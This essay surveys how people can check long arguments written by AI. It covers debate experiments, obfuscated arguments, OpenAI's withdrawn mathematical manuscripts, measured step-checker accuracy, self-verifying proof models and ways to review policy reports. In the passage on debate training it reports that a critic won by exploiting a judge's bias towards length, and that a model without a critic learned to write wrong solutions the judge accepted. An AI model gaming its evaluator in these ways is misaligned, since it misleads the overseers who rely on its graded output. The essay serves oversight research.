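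A critic seems to help only if it has information the judge lacks and the judge checks its claims. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had AI critics comment on answers to programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings of debaters and judges, this raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, with right and wrong answers weighted equally. Most of the gain came from rejecting more wrong answers.

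The other two pairings showed no benefit. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one good objection may help as much as a long debate, at least on problems like these.

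A critic can also win by persuading the judge that a correct answer is wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. When they didn't limit the length of the criticisms, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for useful explanation.

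With the limit, debate worked better than training without a critic. When there was no critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With debate, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near its peak much longer. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the correct answers. The judge only had to decide whether the final answer was correct, so a solution with bad reasoning and a correct answer would have counted as a success.

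In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models for prover-estimator debate itself, using questions about long reading passages. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice barely changed. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models learn in training, but say the result doesn't refute the theory. Their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters and often broke a claim into parts that had little to do with it. A debate can't go well if Alice's claims don't support her answer, so the experiment is weak evidence of what stronger models could do.

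None of these experiments used long arguments with a deliberately hidden flaw. In 2025 Irving wrote that the experiments since Barnes and Christiano's had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem. An AI critic that reliably finds mistakes in short solutions might still be unable to identify which half of a much longer argument is wrong.

### Do honest arguments have stable versions?

Barnes objects that stability excludes any argument in which errors can build up, including mathematical proofs and other conjunctive arguments. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she said the protocol doesn't solve the examples from her physics debates. A judge can always avoid obfuscated arguments by rejecting everything that might be one. She thinks the hard part is avoiding them without also rejecting honest arguments.

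Brown-Cohen and Irving reply that Alice can often use independent lines of evidence instead. Suppose she wants to show that a bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry. A single mistake might ruin one long calculation, so she could instead offer a shorter calculation, a load test and the record of a similar bridge, and argue that any two of them are enough. Bob would then have to cast doubt on two of the three, and ρ would be 1.5, compared with 3 if she needed them all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that enough independent evidence for each basic claim makes an argument stable. Barnes accepts that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with arguments like this.

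As with other kinds of redundancy, this works only if the lines of evidence are independent, and the protocol doesn't check that they are. Stability is normally needed only to protect honest arguments, but when Alice gets it from separate lines of evidence, a mistaken belief that they are independent can also lead the protocol to accept a wrong answer.

Some knowledge may not come with separate evidence that a person could check. Barnes mentions Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, in which an AI system learns to translate a language without seeing any translations. The system might translate a sentence correctly without being able to give a short, stable argument for its translation. Human experts can have the same problem when they rely on experience they can't spell out.

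Mathematical proofs are less of a problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and debate only the claims that need human judgment. This would help with an argument that combines a long derivation with plenty of separate evidence, but not with a chain of 1,000 judgments about history or policy that all have to be right.

Barnes's objection therefore seems right for long chains of judgments that nobody can replace with separate evidence, and Li and colleagues' later proof strengthens it. The reply may be right for many scientific claims, since researchers already test whether a conclusion still holds when they leave out any one study. Nobody has measured how many important arguments fall into each group. Jacob Pfau suggested a test in which debaters can see a textbook's proof and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem, while the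 judge can't see the proof. He admitted that even in this test, it was unclear what independent evidence would look like.

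## Checking long arguments written by AI

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that one of its internal models had written. It withdrew three of them the next day because an argument in one used +1 where the paper's own convention required −1. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the sign error invalidated that argument and a construction that the other two manuscripts relied on.

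One wrong sign can invalidate a long argument. Suppose a formula assigns a number A(x, y) to each pair of objects, and the author has agreed that swapping the objects multiplies the number by −1. Then A(x, y) + A(y, x) is always zero. An author who forgets the convention and uses +1 gets 2A(x, y) instead, and may go on to build something that works only if the sum isn't zero. The wrong line looks fine by itself, so a reader can find the mistake only by comparing it with a convention that may be many pages earlier.

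OpenAI withdrew the proofs but didn't say the theorems were false. It also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), a report on a Chinese finance site. The revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and replaced an outdated citation. A spokesperson said OpenAI tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it can't repair. This policy roughly matches the distinction between a repairable slip and a fatal flaw.

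A random sample of 20 of the 722 manuscripts would have had an 8% chance of including any of the three, and the checker would still have had to notice the problem.

About 42% to 45% of the manuscripts had machine-checked proofs, depending on the count. Roughly 400 had none, including the three that OpenAI withdrew. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." Two months earlier, for OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model had formalized every argument in Lean.

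The error rate among published proofs also depends on how many problems the model tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives a figure of about 4,000 problems, with the published results in 372 groups. Suppose that for 1% of the problems the model can't solve, it writes a wrong proof that passes every check before publication. Then about 37 of the 372 apparent solutions would be wrong, or one in ten. The 1% is invented, but the example shows how a low error rate per attempt can become a high error rate among the results that someone chooses to publish.

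### When a checker can read everything

Sampling makes sense when reading every step would take too long. Pandit and colleagues needed more than 500 hours of human work, including several rounds of review, to label the 1,860 steps in their test, or about 16 minutes per step. At that rate, a 1,000-step argument would take about 269 hours. An AI model can read all 1,000 steps with far less human work, so a reader with access to one no longer has to rely on a sample of 20.

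The limits are then the proportion of errors the checker catches (which may be lower on page 200 than on page 2), its false alarms, and any blind spots it shares with other checkers.

Many tests report an average that hides the sensitivity. Besides the average, A, of a model's accuracy on correct steps and on wrong ones, Pandit and colleagues give the harmonic mean, H, of the same two figures. Together A and H determine the two accuracies, which are

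A ± √(A × (A − H)).

For GPT-5, A is 86.53% and H is 85.83%, which gives about 94% and 79%. The formula doesn't show which is which, but weaker models passed nearly every step, so the table assumes that the higher figure is for correct steps:

| Model, tested in 2025 | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% |
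| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |

GPT-4.1's average was 56%, which sounds mediocre rather than useless, but it caught only about one wrong step in seven.

Suppose a checker with GPT-5's rates reads a 1,000-step argument with one flawed step. It has a 79% chance of catching the flaw, compared with 2% for a perfect reader who samples 20 steps. It also raises about 57 false objections. At 16 minutes each, a person would need about 15 hours to settle them, still much less than 269 hours.

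When asked to find the first wrong step in a solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded for about 52% of flawed solutions and wrongly objected to about 48% of correct ones. These results are probably too optimistic for long arguments, because the solutions in the test had only about nine steps each.

A checker's good score on an easier test is weak evidence that it will catch errors on a harder one. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to grade steps, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on the same task in the harder test by Pandit and colleagues. Stronger models have replaced all the models tested since October 2025, so we can infer little from their scores about what the best checkers can do now.

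### Checking one block at a time

Language models tend to do worse on a task as their input gets longer. Barkallah and colleagues designed their format partly to avoid this problem. In their method, published in May 2026, a model rewrites the proof as short blocks and checks each one separately. Another call to the model then sorts the objections, since some may concern typos or harmless ambiguities. The process runs several times, and the proof must pass every time.

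In one example, from a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, an early lemma showed that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later lemma treated this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S had the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition and not the second. The checker rejected the later lemma because the rewritten block put the original claim beside the proof's use of it. OpenAI's sign error was similar, since the line containing it conflicted with a convention stated elsewhere.

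On short competition solutions, the block method caught about as many errors as an ordinary reading of the whole proof. On research papers, which are longer, it found clearly more errors and raised fewer objections that didn't match a known error, though some of those objections may still have been right.

Rewriting creates a new risk, because a model can fix or break a step while restating it. Barkallah and colleagues therefore added an optional loop in which the model compares the rewritten proof with the original and corrects any differences. A person can do the same for the few blocks that matter most.

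### Errors in published papers

Most papers are longer than competition solutions and lack their clear rules. SPOT, a test from May 2025 by Son, Hong and colleagues, uses 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its objections matched a known error. The other models scored near zero.

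Models also rarely found the same error again when they repeated the task. A checker that finds an error in one run out of eight has some ability to recognise it, so more runs may help, but they also produce more objections to read.

More recent results are much better. In Litvak's 2026 test on psychology papers, the best system caught 71 of 100 errors. This figure isn't directly comparable with SPOT's, because Litvak planted the errors, while SPOT's came from real corrections. Planted errors are probably easier to catch in at least one respect, since the person planting them already knows what an error looks like, while an error that survived peer review has already got past several readers.

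Errors can also get past checks by AI. In February 2026, OpenAI released attempts at ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI's internal model had exchanged drafts with ChatGPT, partly for verification. After hearing from experts, OpenAI thought at least five attempts were probably correct, but one it had been confident in turned out to be wrong.

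### Models that check their own proofs

If a model can find errors in proofs, its developers can train it to find them in its own. Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with DeepSeekMath-V2, which they released in November 2025. They first trained a verifier, a model that lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier could get the score right while inventing the problems, so they trained another model to check whether the problems were real.

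They then trained a model to write proofs and assess them. Most of the reward depended on the proof's score, and the rest on the honesty of the assessment. A bad proof therefore earned more reward if the assessment identified the error than if it called the proof correct, and fixing the error first earned even more.

With many attempts per problem, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. The search for a proof could stop once a candidate had passed 64 checks in a row. If each check independently caught a flawed proof half the time, a flawed proof would almost never pass all 64. But if 2% of flawed proofs contained a kind of mistake that the verifier never notices, those proofs would pass no matter how many times they were checked.

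Using a checker during writing also makes its later verdict less informative. If an author revises an argument until a checker flags nothing, a reader who runs the same checker will almost always get a clean result, whether or not the argument is sound, because any errors left are ones the checker misses.

A reader needs to know which models the author used to check the argument, and to use a different one if possible. Even a different model may help less than expected, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

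### Are AI proofs harder for people to check?

People could still check AI proofs themselves, as they check each other's, but Tanswell and Berg argue in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that AI proofs are harder to check. They call this the "reverse centaur" argument. A centaur here is a person who uses a machine as an assistant, and a reverse centaur is a person who has become the machine's assistant.

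Long arguments written by AI are harder to check partly because good writing no longer shows that the author was careful. A person who can write a fluent page about Selmer groups has usually spent years studying them, but a language model can write an equally fluent page in which one lemma is false. Readers who check less closely when the prose sounds expert can therefore miss the false lemma.

AI errors may turn up where people don't expect them. A referee learns from experience where human authors go wrong, for instance in a limit taken too quickly or a case dismissed as "similar". A model might handle these steps correctly and then misquote a standard definition, which makes checking suspicious steps first less effective.

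The first reason may be less of a change than it seems, because fluency and reputation misled people before AI. Voevodsky's false lemma survived for years partly because readers trusted him. A mathematician who distrusts every AI proof might check it more carefully than a paper by a famous colleague, as one of Weber's participants did in unfamiliar fields.

A reader can also ask an AI model to expand any step as many times as necessary, whereas a human author may lose patience or no longer be alive. However, OpenAI's readers couldn't question the model that wrote the 722 manuscripts because outsiders had no access to it. TechSpot reports that OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 results. Readers could ask other models, but those would be interpreting the text, much as a colleague would.

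The manuscripts give some support to Tanswell and Berg's claim. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) write in *oai-math-revised* that the manuscripts can be hard to understand and can have incomplete citations, and they have invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help revise them. But many papers written by humans are hard to understand too, and poor exposition is easier to fix than a false lemma.

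Publishing hundreds of proofs at once also weakens a common reason for trusting published mathematics, that somebody would have noticed a serious error by now. Tanswell and Berg discuss the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof takes up thousands of pages. Even mathematicians who worked on the proof believe it contains many errors, but they think experts could easily fix them all. That confidence depends on years of expert attention, which 722 new manuscripts can't all get.

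A fair test would give referees proofs by people and by AI models, matched for length and subject, without revealing who wrote each one. If the referees found a smaller share of the errors in the AI proofs, the claim would be right for those referees and models. Researchers would need to repeat the test for new models, which may make different mistakes.

Tanswell and Berg also argue that AI proofs can't provide properly mathematical justification even if they become arbitrarily reliable, a claim that no such test could settle. Their argument resembles a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit ordinary addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same results when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. No list of past answers shows which rule the person was following.

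In the same way, a model could use the word "continuous" correctly in every case anyone has tried and still mean something slightly different by it. Spot-checking can't rule this out, because a finite sample of correct uses doesn't determine the rule. But Kripke intended the puzzle to apply to people too, so to single out AI, Tanswell and Berg need a reason to believe that human mathematicians share concepts in a way that models don't. A shared training and way of life might be such a reason, though models learn from the writing of the same mathematicians.

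Formalization answers part of the worry, because it leaves people only the definitions and the final statement to interpret.

### Asking authors to explain their work

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to find out whether authors understand what they submit. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee observes that AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. Each submission to the 2027 conference needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and name their authors, and no one may submit more than five. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

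An explanation tests whether the author understands the proof, which a sample of lines can't do. An author who understands it can say which lemma resolves the main difficulty and why an easier approach fails. Explaining proofs has also exposed errors, including Voevodsky's false lemma and the gap in Wiles's proof.

But viewers can't ask a video questions, and Nick Katz exposed the gap in Wiles's proof by asking a question, after an earlier lecture had failed to reveal it. An author could also read out a script that an AI model wrote. A short live conversation would test understanding better, but it would take reviewers more time. By November 2026, STOC's public list had 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as either of the two previous conferences received. Ten minutes of questions for each would take 278 hours.

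The video also tests the author rather than the proof. Baker understood his proof well enough to use its main idea again, but the proof was still wrong. An honest, well-informed author is evidence that somebody has thought about the argument. That evidence is more useful now that people can submit proofs they haven't read.

### Arguments that nobody can formalize

Most long arguments that affect people's lives aren't proofs. Suppose a council with two fire stations asks an AI system whether it can close the eastern one. The system writes a 300-page report with about 600 steps. It concludes that the council can close the station, because the average response time would rise to 6.8 minutes, still under the national target of 8.

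The calculation is simple. After the closure, 80% of calls would get a fire engine in 5 minutes, and the other 20%, in the east, would wait 14:

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 14 = 6.8.

Suppose the arithmetic in a report on a town's fire engine plan is right, but the town has a target that requires engines to reach 90% of calls within 8 minutes. Under the plan they would reach only 80% in time, so the town would miss the target. An AI checker could verify every number in the report without noticing this, unless it also read the target.

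Several checks still work on a report like this. An AI model can compare every figure and quotation with its source, repeat every calculation and list every place where a key term appears. These checks have fairly clear answers, and a person can quickly confirm any problem the model reports. The council can also apply the report's method to a town that has already closed a station and see whether it predicts what happened there.

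Checking for omissions requires a different approach. Before reading the report, a fire officer could write down the questions that any such report should answer, such as what happens when two fires start at once. Writing them first helps because someone who has just read 300 confidently written pages may find it hard to think of what is missing. For a safety assessment, two engineers could each list the hazards separately. Pólya's method then gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both engineers missed, provided they don't tend to overlook the same ones.

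A reader can also ask how wrong each premise could be before the conclusion changes. If the report is right that the target concerns the average, the answers are:

| Premise | What the conclusion can tolerate |
|---|---|
| 20% of calls come from the east | Anything up to 33% |
| Those calls would take 14 minutes | Anything up to 20 minutes |
| The target concerns the average | No error at all |

The last premise is the one to check first. It takes a few minutes to look up, and if it is false, the other 599 steps don't matter. A random sample of 20 steps would have included it only about 3% of the time.

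The limits in the table apply to one premise at a time. If 30% of calls came from the east and took 18 minutes, each figure would be within its own limit, but the average would be 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 18 = 8.9 minutes, which is too long. A careful reviewer therefore also tests plausible combinations, especially when one cause could affect both premises. For example, new housing in the east could increase calls and slow traffic.

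Some premises are judgments that no source can confirm. For example, a report for a town council might assume that residents would accept slower service in return for lower taxes. An AI checker can examine whether a survey supports this and whether it covered the right people, but it can't establish the assumption as fact. A reviewer can help most by showing the councillors that the recommendation depends on this assumption, so that they can decide for themselves. An opponent in a debate who knows the town could do the same, if one is available.

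### What a reviewer should report

Reviewers of long documents often report little more than "We reviewed the report and found no significant errors." They may have spent a month on the work or an hour on the executive summary. A reader can't conclude much from this statement without knowing which errors the reviewer would have caught.

A better review of the fire station report might read like this:

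> We reviewed the version dated 3 March. Two AI models from different companies read all 600 steps. The report's author had used one of them while writing. We had added 20 errors to a copy, and together the models found 15. They raised 44 objections to the original, and a person judged each one. Six were right, and the author has corrected those errors. A person also read 50 steps. We chose 30 because the conclusion depends on them and drew the other 20 at random after receiving the final text. We didn't check the traffic model's code. The conclusion fails if the response target doesn't concern the average, if the western station can't handle two fires at once, or if the council builds the planned estate in the east. We haven't independently confirmed any of these points.

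The review is short but useful. The planted errors suggest that the models catch about three quarters of such errors. The last sentence identifies what the council should look up before it votes, and in this example looking it up would have revealed the mistake.

How the reviewer chose the steps matters as much as how many they checked. A reviewer can learn something about the report's general quality from twenty random steps, but very little from twenty that the author suggested, because the author may have picked the strongest ones. Steps chosen for their importance are better for finding a fatal flaw, but the reviewer can't apply their error rate to the rest of the report.

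The reviewer should draw any random sample after the author has submitted the final text, for the same reason that a PCP verifier tosses its coins after the proof is fixed. The date of the version also matters, because OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts within a day of publishing them. Someone who approved one of them on 6 October might have approved a statement that was no longer in it on 7 October.

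The hardest part is listing the failures that would invalidate the conclusion, and the list may be incomplete. The author can draft it, but someone else should add to it, because an author who has overlooked a premise will also leave it off the list. In OpenAI's case, a list for the first withdrawn manuscript could have included its sign convention, and lists for the other two could have included the construction they borrowed. A reader with ten minutes would then have known what to check.
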